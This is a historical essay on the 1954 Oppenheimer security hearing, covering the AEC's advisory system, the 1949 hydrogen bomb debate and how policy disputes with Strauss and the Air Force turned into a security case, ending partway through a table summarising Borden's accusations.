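# The 1954 Oppenheimer security hearing and the political vulnerability of dissenting advisers

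## What was a security clearance, and why did an adviser need one?

A security clearance is official permission to see classified information. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the design of the first atomic bombs, needed one to advise the government on nuclear weapons, as he had done since the war. In June 1954 the United States Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the five-member civilian body that ran American nuclear weapons work, voted four to one to deny him a clearance. The Secretary of Energy vacated that decision in December 2022, according to the Department of Energy's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*.

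Nobody charged Oppenheimer with a crime, and he kept his academic post. Linder (2020), in *The Security Hearing of J. Robert Oppenheimer (1954)*, nevertheless calls him the most prominent victim of the McCarthy era, the years around 1950 when accusations of Communist sympathy ended many American careers. Losing his security clearance mattered so much because of the way the government took advice about nuclear weapons.

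### The Commission and its advisers

Oppenheimer was a professor of theoretical physics at Berkeley, with no Nobel Prize and no administrative experience, when General Leslie Groves chose him in 1942 to direct the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Groves was the army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 made Oppenheimer a celebrity, with his face on magazine covers, and officials began to consult him on matters well outside physics. *J. R. Oppenheimer to K. D. Nichols* (1954), his written answer to the charges against him, lists some of this work. He testified to Congress on the postwar management of atomic energy, spent two months on the panel that helped prepare an American plan for international control, and then advised the officials who took the plan to the United Nations.

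In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the U.S. Congress transferred domestic control of the bomb from the army to the AEC. The President appointed the AEC's five commissioners with the Senate's consent, and they could hold no other job. The Act did not require any of them to know physics, so it also created a General Advisory Committee (GAC) to advise them on "scientific and technical matters relating to materials, production, and research and development". The President appointed its nine civilian members, who would meet at least four times a year and receive $50 a day. The GAC could only make recommendations to the AEC, which made the decisions.

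The first members included James Conant, the president of Harvard, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, and executives from du Pont and the United Fruit Company. They elected Oppenheimer chairman at their first meeting, in January 1947, and kept him in that post until his term ended in 1952.

In that last year the members, including Oppenheimer, published an account of how they worked, *A report by the AEC General Advisory Committee* (Buckley, Conant and colleagues, 1952). They reported 30 meetings in five and a half years, each lasting two or three days. After each one the chairman wrote a letter of advice to the chairman of the AEC. The letter was usually very highly classified, and the advice was almost always unanimous. The members had decided against hiring staff, apart from a part-time secretary, and against cultivating their own sources. If they wanted to question a laboratory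 director, they asked the AEC to arrange it, and if they lacked facts for a decision, they suggested how the AEC might gather them. They reasoned that their advice would be useful only so far as the AEC understood and accepted it, so acting like a rival agency would defeat the committee's purpose. They admitted that, as a result, they were often "rather remote from the realities" of the decisions they advised on.

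They also admitted that the work went beyond technical questions. They had given views on subjects including the custody of atomic weapons, the need for weapons tests and the objectives of the hydrogen bomb programme. The hydrogen bomb would matter most, because in October 1949 the committee advised against an all-out effort to build it.

### Character, associations and loyalty

Almost everything the GAC discussed was "restricted data", which Congress had defined as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material that goes into them, and using that material for power. This information was secret from the start and stayed secret until the AEC decided that publishing it would do no harm. *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American secrecy rules, describes this as a continuation of the Manhattan Project's "comprehensive, rigid controls". Anyone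 who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could be sentenced to death. The permit that gave access to the AEC's weapons secrets was called a Q clearance.

Before granting access, the AEC needed an FBI report on the person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and had to determine that access would "not endanger the common defense or security". Congress set this rule in 1946, shortly after a Soviet cipher clerk's defection in Canada had led to 22 arrests there, and applied it to people who already held wartime clearances. They could keep working while the FBI investigated, so Oppenheimer had already chaired the GAC for seven months when the AEC voted unanimously to give him a Q clearance in August 1947. Similarly, during the war, Groves picked him for Los Alamos in the autumn of 1942 and had to order that he be cleared the following July.

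The Act's section on restricted data gave people whom the AEC refused to clear no right to take the matter to a federal appeals court, though the same Act gave that right to inventors who disliked the royalty the AEC had set on a patent. The AEC heard Oppenheimer's case under its own procedures.

Loyalty is only one of the three words in the test, and much of the public confusion about the case comes from forgetting the other two. A disloyal person serves another power, while a security risk is anyone officials judge unsafe to trust with secrets. A patriotic person can be a security risk because of drink, carelessness or exposure to blackmail. Eugene Zuckert, one of the four commissioners who voted against Oppenheimer, complained that many people heard "security risk" as an accusation of treachery. Zuckert (1954), in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, wrote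 that Oppenheimer was a security risk even though the evidence did not justify calling him disloyal. The majority opinion of the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) likewise held that disloyalty would disqualify a person, but so would "substantial defects of character" or dangerous associations.

Zuckert argued that every human being is a security risk to some degree, since anyone who feels pain or loves a family is open to pressure. Officials therefore have to estimate how much risk a person poses and then decide whether to take it, "in view of what is at stake and the job to be done". Groves had reasoned in much the same way in 1943, when he ordered Oppenheimer's clearance despite knowing of his left-wing associations, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". Eleven years later Kenneth Nichols, the AEC's general manager, wrote that Oppenheimer was "far from being indispensable". Campbell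 (1954), in the same *Decision and Opinions*, quoted that passage with approval in explaining his own vote. The majority believed that the 1954 hearing had brought out damaging new information. But on Zuckert's method, the case for a clearance can also weaken without any new information about the person, because the government needs them less.

Henry Smyth, a physicist and the only commissioner to vote for Oppenheimer, thought this far too loose. In his dissent in the *Decision and Opinions*, Smyth (1954) argued that the only issue was whether a person might reveal secrets, intentionally or not. Character and associations mattered only as evidence of that risk. He pointed out that investigators had watched Oppenheimer for much of eleven years, checking his mail and telephone calls, and that nothing in the record indicated that he had ever revealed a secret.

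The Act lists character and associations without tying them to leaks, which supports Zuckert's reading, but the finding it requires is about danger to the country's defence, which supports Smyth's. The AEC's own criteria, which Smyth quoted, called for "an overall, commonsense judgment". So in practice, whoever held office when the case came up could choose between a narrow test and a wide one.

### A licence to advise

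A nuclear weapons adviser in 1950 could not carry on an informed public argument from published figures, as an economist can after losing a government post. In the 1949 dispute over the hydrogen bomb, for example, nobody had a design that worked, and the bomb looked likely to need large amounts of tritium, a form of hydrogen that the AEC could make only by diverting reactors from producing plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs. To judge whether that trade was a good one, an adviser had to see the design calculations and the reactor figures. These were restricted data, as were the discussions of them at meetings.

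Zuckert described what a clearance did for Oppenheimer after he left the GAC and became an AEC consultant. Los Alamos kept sending him reports on "the most intimate details" of its weapons work, and scientists on secret projects could ask his opinion. Other government agencies relied on the AEC's clearance when they wanted to consult him. One White House-level panel, the Science Advisory Committee of the Office of Defense Mobilization, had just written that it would need his counsel for a major study. Zuckert doubted that more than a handful of people at the highest levels had received as much sensitive information.

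The consultancy itself was small by comparison. Nichols found that the AEC had called on Oppenheimer only three times since he left the GAC, for two days each time, and his contract was due to expire on 30 June 1954 anyway. The AEC could have let it lapse and stopped consulting him. Zuckert seriously considered this but rejected it because scientists and other agencies would keep asking for Oppenheimer, which would raise the issue of his access again. Zuckert said he wanted a clear answer on security, and he wrote that Oppenheimer's advice had played no part in his vote. Whatever the motive, withdrawing a clearance that other agencies rely on can do an expert much more harm than ceasing to consult him, because it can cut him off from nearly all his clients instead of one.

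It can also do so without addressing whether the expert was right. Officials who disliked the GAC's view of the hydrogen bomb in 1949 had to argue about physics, production and Soviet intentions, but a finding on character requires no such arguments. The interruption can also begin before there is a finding. Nichols (1953), in *K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer*, suspended both Oppenheimer's employment and his access, "effective immediately", nearly four months before the hearing opened. A suspended adviser may still speak in public, but he cannot cite the secret evidence behind his earlier advice or see what has come in since, so his opponents can always reply that he no longer knows the facts.

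A government with secrets to protect cannot let its advisers clear themselves, so someone else must decide who holds a clearance. By 1950, the United States had new reasons to be strict.

### The climate after 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, which shocked many Americans. Early in 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked at Los Alamos with the British team, confessed to having passed bomb secrets to Soviet intelligence. Because he had been a trusted insider, his case made it hard to dismiss worries about scientists' politics as mere prejudice. Within weeks Senator Joseph McCarthy of Wisconsin was claiming that Communists had infiltrated the State Department, and his name became attached to a style of accusation often based on little evidence.

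People close to Oppenheimer had already felt the change. His brother Frank, a former Communist, lost his university job, could not find work in physics for a decade and took up cattle ranching in Colorado. Two of Robert Oppenheimer's former students, David Bohm and Bernard Peters, eventually left the country. A third, Rossi Lomanitz, ended up working as a labourer.

The formal rules tightened in 1953. Under President Truman's loyalty programme of 1947, officials originally had to decide whether there were reasonable grounds to believe a federal employee disloyal. Eisenhower (1953), in *Executive Order 10450*, replaced this test with a requirement that each person's employment be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". The change shifted the benefit of the doubt from the employee to the government. The order directed investigators to look for any sign of unreliability,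 false statements, excessive drinking and "sympathetic association" with subversives, among much else. It also covered consultants, and it required agencies to review the cases of people investigated under Truman's programme and decide them again where the earlier standard had been weaker.

Nichols cited both the 1946 Act and the new order when he suspended Oppenheimer. The majority of the three-member board that heard the case also used the order's language, reporting that they could not conclude that reinstatement would be "clearly consistent" with the country's security interests. That conclusion was much easier to reach than a finding that he was dangerous. But the standard did not make the result inevitable, since Smyth applied it to the same record and found that Oppenheimer met it.

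### Timeline, 1942 to 1954

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1942 | Groves chooses Oppenheimer to direct the future Los Alamos laboratory. |
| 20 July 1943 | Groves orders his wartime clearance "without delay", despite the information in his security file. |
| August 1945 | The United States drops atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. |
| 10 December 1946 | Truman appoints Oppenheimer to the GAC. |
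| 3 January 1947 | The GAC elects him chairman at its first meeting. |
| 11 August 1947 | The AEC votes unanimously to grant him a Q clearance. |
| August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests an atomic bomb. |
| October 1949 | The GAC advises against a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. |
| January 1950 | Truman decides to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. |
| Mid-1952 | Oppenheimer's GAC term ends and he becomes a consultant to the AEC. |
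| 27 April 1953 | Eisenhower signs Executive Order 10450. |
| Mid-1953 | The AEC renews the consultancy, with the contract to run until 30 June 1954. |
| 7 November 1953 | William Borden, a former congressional aide, sends the FBI a letter accusing Oppenheimer. |
| 23 December 1953 | Nichols suspends his clearance. |
| 12 April to 6 May 1954 | The AEC's Personnel Security Board, with Gordon Gray in the chair, hears the case. |
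| 27 May 1954 | The board recommends, by two to one, against restoring the clearance. |
| 29 June 1954 | The AEC issues its decision denying him access, one day before his contract expires. |

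## What did the advisers say about the hydrogen bomb in 1949, and were they right?

In October 1949 the AEC asked the GAC whether the United States should answer the Soviet atomic test with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. All eight members present advised against it. Their technical forecast held up well, and there is a good case that the country could have followed their advice safely. There is less support for their hope that American restraint would set an example.

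An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei (fission). A hydrogen bomb also fuses light nuclei. Fusion needs temperatures like those inside the sun, and in 1949 the only promising way to reach them was to explode an atomic bomb next to the fuel. Physicists called the version then under study the Super. Its main fuel, a heavy form of hydrogen called deuterium, was cheap, and designers could add as much as a bomber or ship could carry.

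The AEC envisioned a weapon with 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, so a thousandfold increase multiplies the radius by ten and the area by a hundred. Congressional staff accordingly wrote in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *The Hydrogen Bomb and International Control* (1950) that a hydrogen bomb might cause the same damage within ten miles that the Hiroshima bomb had caused within one.

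### The report of 30 October 1949

The AEC asked about more than physics. The commissioners wanted to know "whether the nation would use such a weapon if it could be built" and what it would be worth militarily compared with fission bombs. Herbert York, a physicist who worked on the hydrogen bomb and became the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, quoted the request in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975).

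The General Advisory Committee (1949) met over a weekend, heard from diplomats, intelligence staff and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and wrote a report in three parts. In Part I the members asked for more nuclear weapons. They thought the AEC was producing fissile material too slowly, and they wanted it to study new plants and low-grade ores at high priority, without rejecting projects merely because they were expensive. They also wanted more work on tactical atomic weapons, for use against armies in the field, and strongly favoured the "booster", an atomic bomb with a little fusion fuel to make it more efficient. York stressed this part because people had so often suggested that Oppenheimer and his colleagues opposed nuclear weapons in general, when they opposed only the Super.

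Part II gave the technical assessment. Designers would almost certainly need tritium to ignite the deuterium. Only a full test would show whether a design worked, and finding one that did might take many tests. Even so, the members thought that "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They expected it to devastate hundreds of square miles, but could not tell whether it would destroy a given area more cheaply than atomic bombs.

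One member, Lee DuBridge, the president of Caltech, worked out more fully that December how many atomic bombs the country would give up for each Super. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) gives his arithmetic. DuBridge thought that for any realistic target, thirty atomic bombs would do about as well as one Super. Each Super would use the fissile material of four atomic bombs, plus tritium that took up enough reactor time to make four more. Building one therefore meant giving up eight atomic bombs to get the effect of thirty. After allowing for the extra time and effort, he put the Super's advantage at only two or three to one.

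In Part III the members said that they all hoped the world could avoid these weapons, were reluctant to see the United States take the initiative, and thought it wrong "at the present moment" to commit the country to an all-out effort. They also asked the AEC to declassify enough information for a public statement of policy. The ninth member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer two weeks earlier that he deplored the prospect of a huge effort on the bomb but could not conclude that the country should refrain.

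### Two reasons for saying no

The eight disagreed about how binding the refusal should be, so they attached two statements. Conant drafted the majority annex, and Oppenheimer, DuBridge, Oliver Buckley, Hartley Rowe and Cyril Smith signed it with him. "We believe a super bomb should never be produced," they wrote. Using it would mean deciding to slaughter a vast number of civilians, and it might become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that building an American Super would not deter the Soviet Union from building its own, and that the large American stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply to an attack. Holding back would let the country provide "by example some limitations on the totality of war".

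Fermi and Rabi used harsher language than the majority but proposed a more flexible policy. They called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the President to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it. They argued that the pledge would not need inspectors, because a country would have to test the weapon and instruments would very probably detect the test or the preparations for it. Galison and Bernstein describe this as a middle way between the majority and the bomb's supporters, since it implied that the United States might build the bomb if the Soviet Union went ahead.

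Both statements had gaps. Fermi and Rabi did not explain why the country would need a Super in that case, given their view that atomic bombs were enough for retaliation. Nobody explained why members who had endorsed slow work on the Super since early 1947 now wanted to renounce it. Oppenheimer had changed his mind especially fast. On 21 October he thought it would be folly to oppose the weapon, and nine days later he signed the majority annex. He later gave Conant much of the credit, and suggested to an interviewer in 1957 that going along with Conant had been a mistake. He said his secretary was surprised when she saw the report and predicted that it would get him into a lot of trouble.

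Part of the trouble was that the members made little effort to separate technical, strategic and moral judgements. The GAC was as well placed as anyone to forecast the odds of success within five years. But generals had at least as good a claim to judge whether atomic bombs could deter a country armed with Supers, and physicists had no special authority on whether it was wrong to build a weapon of genocide. Even in the technical part of their report, just after estimating the damage, the members wrote that using the Super would carry further than the atomic bomb "the policy of exterminating civilian populations".

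In the advisers' defence, the AEC had asked them for more than physics, and the commissioners told President Truman that they too would have been remiss to consider only cost and feasibility. But combining moral and technical arguments made it easy for anyone who disliked the conclusion to suspect that moral feeling had influenced the technical doubts. York replied that the advisers had given the bomb a better than even chance of success, an estimate he thought could hardly have been more positive given what anyone knew in 1949. He seems right, since advisers who wanted to kill the project with false pessimism would not have written that. The suspicion persisted, and in December 1953 Nichols listed Oppenheimer's opposition to the bomb among the charges against him.

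### The case for building it

The bomb's most persistent advocate was Edward Teller, a physicist who had worked on the idea since 1942. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, joined him in lobbying Washington. Their chief allies there were Lewis Strauss, an AEC commissioner, and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC.

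Strauss made the argument most concisely in three written questions to his fellow commissioner Henry Smyth. He asked whether the Soviets could build a Super and whether they might try, and Smyth answered yes to both. Strauss then asked whether the United States could risk not having one. "I don't know," Smyth wrote, and asked in return whether the country could risk the international situation it would have helped to create.

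The commissioners split three to two, and their chairman, David Lilienthal, sent their views to Truman in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949). Lilienthal, Smyth and Sumner Pike opposed building the bomb at that time. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controls, and to go ahead with the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. Dean thought a public renunciation would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly, frighten Western Europe and have "no good effect on the Kremlin". All five accepted that the Soviets could probably develop the weapon in about the time the Americans would need. The GAC majority had been considerably less pessimistic, writing that it was "by no means certain" that the Soviets would have one within a decade.

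McMahon attacked the moral argument by asking Truman what the difference was between burning 1,000 square miles with one Super and doing it with 143 atomic bombs. The question was awkward for the committee, which had just asked for more atomic bombs. DuBridge's best answer was that a person could object to the Super without thinking the atomic bomb moral. He argued that if the country already stood on bad moral ground, that was a reason to improve its position.

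The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb and the United States not to. They valued it as a deterrent and thought it would be cheap enough. But Robert LeBaron, the Pentagon's main link with the AEC, admitted to the GAC's secretary that analysts had not yet thought deeply about how to use the Super or what it would add to existing bombs.

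### Truman's decision

Truman gave the question to a committee of three: Lilienthal; Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, who favoured the bomb; and Secretary of State Dean Acheson, whose vote was likely to decide it. Acheson, a friend of Oppenheimer's, heard him out that autumn but could not follow his reasoning. "How can you persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm 'by example'?" he asked a colleague. After talking to Acheson, Oppenheimer expected to lose and dropped his plan to appeal to Truman.

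The debate was almost entirely secret. In November a senator let slip on television that the United States was working on the bomb, and Truman responded by forbidding officials and scientific advisers to discuss it in public. By late January Smyth and Pike were wavering. On 31 January 1950 the three members of Truman's special committee, Lilienthal reluctantly, recommended going ahead at least as far as a test, and Truman agreed in a seven-minute meeting. He announced that he had directed the AEC to continue work on all atomic weapons, including "the so-called hydrogen or super bomb". In March, after Fuchs's confession and a bleak new assessment of what atomic bombing could achieve, he secretly ordered preparations for production too, although no one yet knew how to build a hydrogen bomb.

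Galison and Bernstein doubt that the arguments of either the GAC or Teller's side made a decisive difference, given what Truman and Acheson already believed. Lilienthal took the news to the GAC that afternoon and found the meeting "like a funeral party". Some members asked whether they should resign. He urged them to stay, and Oppenheimer, who needed special encouragement, did. Oppenheimer therefore remained the chief scientific adviser to a programme he had opposed, and any doubt he expressed about it could look like obstruction.

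Oppenheimer expressed several doubts about the Super, the hydrogen bomb design then under study, and he had good reason. Calculations in 1950 by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam indicated that the deuterium would not keep burning. Estimates of the tritium needed kept rising. Dean, by then the AEC's chairman, told Congress in November that building a single hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 or 150 ordinary atomic bombs. That winter a panel under Oppenheimer concluded that the Super was unlikely within five years and that Los Alamos should concentrate on fission weapons. The panel included several supporters of the hydrogen bomb, among them Nichols, then a general, who would suspend Oppenheimer's clearance three years later. Strauss complained to Dean that Oppenheimer was "sabotaging" the project.

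### The design that worked

The panel's forecast was out of date within months. The Super required an atomic bomb to make deuterium hot enough to burn, but the deuterium lost its heat too quickly. In March 1951 Teller and Ulam proposed first compressing the fuel to a very high density, using energy carried by the atomic bomb's X-rays. Nuclei in dense fuel are closer together and collide more often, so more of them can fuse before the fuel cools or flies apart. In theory, this made the weapon practical and comparatively cheap.

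Oppenheimer hosted a meeting on the new design at Princeton in June 1951 and, by Teller's account, warmly supported it. He explained in 1954 that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it afterwards. Fermi and Rabi, who had also opposed the bomb, both worked on it part-time. So did Hans Bethe, who had headed theoretical physics at wartime Los Alamos and had called the weapon morally wrong in early 1950. Bethe had always said he would help if the Soviets might get it first, and he now believed there was a race.

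The new design resolved the objections about cost, tritium and feasibility, but not the one in the majority annex, where Oppenheimer and five others had argued that the dangers to mankind outweighed any military advantage. A bomb that worked well was, if anything, more dangerous. The kindest reading is that the moral judgement had always depended on a real chance of stopping the weapon, and that by mid-1951 Oppenheimer thought that chance had gone. But he never said this so clearly, and the AEC's lawyer would press him hard on the report at the hearing.

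Scientists also disagreed about whether the GAC had delayed the bomb. Teller testified in 1954 that it could have been built about four years earlier if Oppenheimer had given it moral support in 1945. Bethe had already written in a 1952 memorandum that the Teller-Ulam idea was an inspiration nobody could have scheduled, and that the calculations of 1950 would have led nearly any scientist to give up. Galison and Bernstein point out the odd result that Teller's critics praised his genius to defend the slow pace of work, while Teller played down his own invention as the natural result of earlier research.

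### How the advice looks in hindsight

Some of what the GAC wrote in 1949 can be compared with events.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Better than even odds of a working weapon within five years | The United States exploded a device equal to ten million tons of TNT after three years, in November 1952. |
| "By no means certain" that the Soviets would have one within a decade | They tested one after six years, in November 1955. |
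| Other countries would object to an American hydrogen bomb | A test in March 1954 contaminated a Japanese fishing crew and set off international protests. |
| Instruments could probably detect another country's test | Eight days after the Soviet test of August 1953, the AEC announced that it had been partly thermonuclear. |

The protests reached the White House. On 6 May 1954, the last day of Oppenheimer's hearing, Eisenhower told his National Security Council that the world might go on thinking of Americans as "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers".

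It is harder to say what would have happened if Truman had followed the advice. York tried to work this out by assuming that the United States gave up the Super, the Soviets did not, and the Americans followed the rest of the GAC's advice by improving their fission bombs and testing the booster. In this scenario, the Soviets would still have exploded the bomb they actually tested in August 1953, which got part of its energy from fusion but was not a Super, and yielded a few hundred thousand tons of TNT. The United States would already have had the 500,000-ton all-fission bomb it tested in November 1952.

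York thought that the Soviet test would have alarmed Washington into a crash programme with broader support than the one of 1950, faster computers and data from the booster. He estimated that this programme would have produced an American Super between September 1955 and April 1956. In his worst plausible case, the Soviets would still have tested theirs in November 1955, so neither side would have led by more than a few months. He did not think such a gap would have mattered, because it takes years to go from a prototype to a stockpile and American production capacity was larger. He thought the Soviets would more likely have taken until 1957 or 1958 without the American test of 1952, which had shown them that a much better design existed and whose fallout might have held clues to it. In return for this small risk, the world would have had a chance that Eisenhower and Khrushchev could agree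 to do without the weapon, though York put that chance at much less than even.

The main argument against the advisers is that American restraint would not have stopped the Soviet Union from pursuing a hydrogen bomb. In November 1945 an emissary of Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who ran the Soviet bomb project, asked the Danish physicist Niels Bohr about a superbomb. In June 1948, nineteen months before Truman's decision, the project's managers set the physicist Igor Tamm and several of his students to study one, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. One of the students was Andrei Sakharov, who became a leading designer of the Soviet bomb and later a famous dissident. In a passage in the American Institute of Physics' *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, he recalled the group's "inner certainty that this work was indispensable".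 He wrote in his memoirs that Moscow would have gone ahead whatever the Americans did, and would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

This is strong evidence against the majority annex, or at least against its hope of leading by example, and Acheson's question was a good one. The evidence also counts against Fermi and Rabi, although their pledge, backed by monitoring, required less trust and was never tried. It does much less damage to York's argument, because he had assumed from the start that the Soviets would carry on. Refuting him would require showing that the Soviets would have reached a true Super well before November 1955, or that the Americans would have been slow to respond. One of his supporting reasons does look weak now, because Soviet equipment seems, on balance, not to have been good enough to learn anything from the fallout of the 1952 test, though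 historians disagree. That makes the long Soviet delay less likely but leaves his worst case largely unchanged.

York's calculation also covers only weapons, whereas Dean had worried about how Americans and Europeans would feel if the Soviets got ahead. Truman had to decide in 1949 without knowing how far the Soviets had got. A 2011 post on Arms Control Wonk, a blog on nuclear policy, accepts the GAC's technical arguments but adds that Truman had good reason to doubt that Stalin would show restraint. Reasonable people could have disagreed about the GAC's advice, which, on the evidence now available, looks militarily safe but unlikely to have stopped the Soviet bomb.

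### Vista, air defence and the disarmament panel

Oppenheimer also gave unwelcome advice on subjects other than the hydrogen bomb. In the early 1950s the Air Force planned to fight a major war mainly by bombing Soviet cities and industry with nuclear weapons. Its budget and its standing among the services depended on that mission, which was assigned to the bombers of its Strategic Air Command. Three times in about a year, Oppenheimer endorsed proposals that favored other priorities.

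Project Vista, a Caltech study led by DuBridge, dealt with the defence of Western Europe. Oppenheimer helped write its top-secret report, which reached the Air Force in early 1952. The group urged the military to prepare to use small atomic weapons against invading armies and to depend less on strategic bombing, which implied that the hydrogen bomb was not very important. These recommendations were close to those in Part I of the GAC's 1949 report. Thomas Finletter, the Secretary of the Air Force, and his senior officers saw the Vista report as an attack on the purpose of their service.

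That summer Oppenheimer took part in a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory on defending North America against Soviet bombers. The group recommended a chain of radar stations across the far north to give several hours' warning of an attack. But supporters of the Strategic Air Command believed that the best defence was to destroy Soviet bombers on the ground, and they feared that the government would pay for the radar by buying fewer American bombers.

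Acheson had meanwhile appointed Oppenheimer to a State Department panel on disarmament, whose members included Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, and Allen Dulles, the deputy director of the CIA. The panel chose to consider the hydrogen bomb again. The first full test was due on 1 November 1952, three days before a presidential election, and the panel proposed postponing it and seeking an agreement with the Soviet Union to ban such tests. The members argued that each side could check from a distance that the other was keeping to a ban, and that a successful American test would spur the Soviets on and prove to them that the weapon was possible. They also thought that the United States and its allies had more targets worth attacking with a hydrogen bomb than the Soviet bloc did.

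Paul Nitze, who ran policy planning at the State Department, answered that the Soviets would use a ban to catch up and then break it. By the time the panel submitted its paper in September, it had almost no allies in Washington. Acheson and Defense Secretary Robert Lovett dismissed the idea in October, and Lovett even suggested that officials destroy the papers on it. Truman never saw the proposal. The panel's final report, in January 1953, was better received. In it, the panel warned that the Soviets would soon have enough bombs to devastate the United States however many more the Americans built, and called for greater candour with the public and more attention to air defence. Eisenhower took up the idea of candour.

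Oppenheimer's advice was fairly consistent. He wanted ways to fight and deter a war besides destroying cities, and he wanted the public to know what a nuclear war would mean. An Air Force general could see the same record as a campaign, first against the largest bomb, then against the strategy for using it, then against its first test. Finletter and his aides came to distrust his motives as well as his conclusions. By the summer of 1952 they were looking into his left-wing past, and the Air Force was trying to keep top-secret documents away from him.

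## How did a policy disagreement become a security case?

The Air Force could keep its own documents from Oppenheimer, but his Q clearance came from the AEC. Lewis Strauss became the AEC's chairman in the summer of 1953. He had pressed for the hydrogen bomb as a commissioner in 1949, and by then he was convinced that Oppenheimer could not be trusted.

### Strauss comes back

Strauss was a wealthy former banker and a loyal Republican. In 1947, as a trustee of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, he recruited Oppenheimer as its director. That same year, he and the other first commissioners of the AEC voted unanimously to clear Oppenheimer. The two men then took opposite sides on most of the major questions before the AEC.

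Oppenheimer had also insulted Strauss in public. In 1949 Strauss objected to exporting radioactive isotopes, which he feared other countries might put to military use, and Oppenheimer testified on the subject to a congressional committee. McMillan (2018) describes the scene in *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer*. Oppenheimer told the committee that you could also use a shovel or a bottle of beer for atomic energy, and he rated the importance of isotopes somewhere between electronic devices and vitamins. People laughed, and Strauss, sitting with the other commissioners, went red. When Oppenheimer asked Joseph Volpe, an AEC lawyer, how he had done, Volpe said, "Too well, Robert, much too well."

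That one day explains only part of the case. Strauss had a real disagreement with Oppenheimer about secrecy, and his allies in the Air Force had grievances of their own. Eisenhower made Strauss White House adviser on atomic energy on 9 March 1953. Three days later Strauss had lunch with Charles Murphy, a writer for *Fortune* magazine and a lieutenant colonel in the Air Force Reserve, who was working on an article about the hydrogen bomb. Strauss checked the article's account of his own role, and Finletter, who had recently stepped down as Secretary of the Air Force, corrected the final draft.

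*Fortune* ran Murphy's article unsigned in May, with a subtitle about Oppenheimer's "persistent campaign to reverse U.S. military strategy". Murphy accused the GAC of obstructing the hydrogen bomb and described a cabal of four scientists, called ZORC, that wanted to build up air defence at the expense of the Strategic Air Command. According to McMillan, the supposed members had never heard of ZORC. The article was unfair, but it was mostly an argument about policy, and a reader who knew the facts could have answered it.

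Oppenheimer, meanwhile, was gaining influence with the new President. Eisenhower liked the disarmament panel's call for candour about nuclear weapons and met Oppenheimer in the Oval Office on 28 May. Strauss had already warned Eisenhower that he had misgivings about Oppenheimer's security record. When Eisenhower offered Strauss the AEC chairmanship as well, Strauss reportedly replied that he "could not do the job" while Oppenheimer kept any connection with nuclear weapons work.

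McMillan hedges the remark with "is said to", and the hedge matters because the remark would be the most direct evidence that Strauss wanted Oppenheimer out months before anyone formally accused him. Eisenhower's diary gives the remark some support. In an entry quoted in the online history *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he recalled that someone, "probably Admiral Strauss", told him when he first took office that Oppenheimer was not to be trusted.

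### An old file

The FBI had opened a file on Oppenheimer in March 1941. Agents had noted his car outside the home of Haakon Chevalier, a friend who taught French at Berkeley, during a meeting that two officials of the California Communist Party also attended. Surveillance continued for more than a decade, and some of the wiretapping was illegal. Strauss and J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, exchanged scores of memoranda and letters about him.

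Anyone who wanted to use the file against Oppenheimer faced two difficulties. Groves in 1943 and the AEC in 1947 had both known of his left-wing past and cleared him anyway. The methods used to gather the evidence were also embarrassing. When the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy considered an investigation in 1953, it recognised that much of the evidence "was probably obtained illegally by the FBI". It decided against investigating, partly for fear of making him a martyr.

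McCarthy became interested in investigating Oppenheimer that spring, and Hoover advised him to do much more preparatory work before going public. Strauss also helped to stop him, writing to Senator Robert Taft, the majority leader, that "some of the so-called evidence will not stand up" and that this was neither the committee nor the time for such an investigation. Strauss was also urging Eisenhower to distrust Oppenheimer, so he seems to have wanted to control how and when Oppenheimer left rather than to protect him.

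### Borden's letter

William Borden, a young lawyer, had been the Joint Committee's executive director and an energetic supporter of the hydrogen bomb. The National Park Service's *People of the AEC William Borden* credits him with influencing Senator McMahon to support it. He first saw Oppenheimer's security file in November 1950 and collected nearly four hundred questions about Oppenheimer over the next three years. He also arranged for a history of the hydrogen bomb programme to identify who was responsible for its delays, and it named Oppenheimer as a primary cause. An expert helping with the history mislaid top-secret papers on a journey, which infuriated Eisenhower. By May 1953 Borden had left the committee, and he went to work for Westinghouse.

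On 7 November 1953, Borden wrote to Hoover that, in his opinion, Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent (*William Borden Letter to J. Edgar Hoover Regarding Oppenheimer*, 1953). He supported this opinion with 22 items in four groups.

| Group | Items | What Borden alleged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Communist relatives, friends, donations and recruits up to April 1942, and frequent contact with Soviet spies |
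| 2 | 4 | An apparent end to the donations in May 1942, then false statements to security officers about the earlier period |
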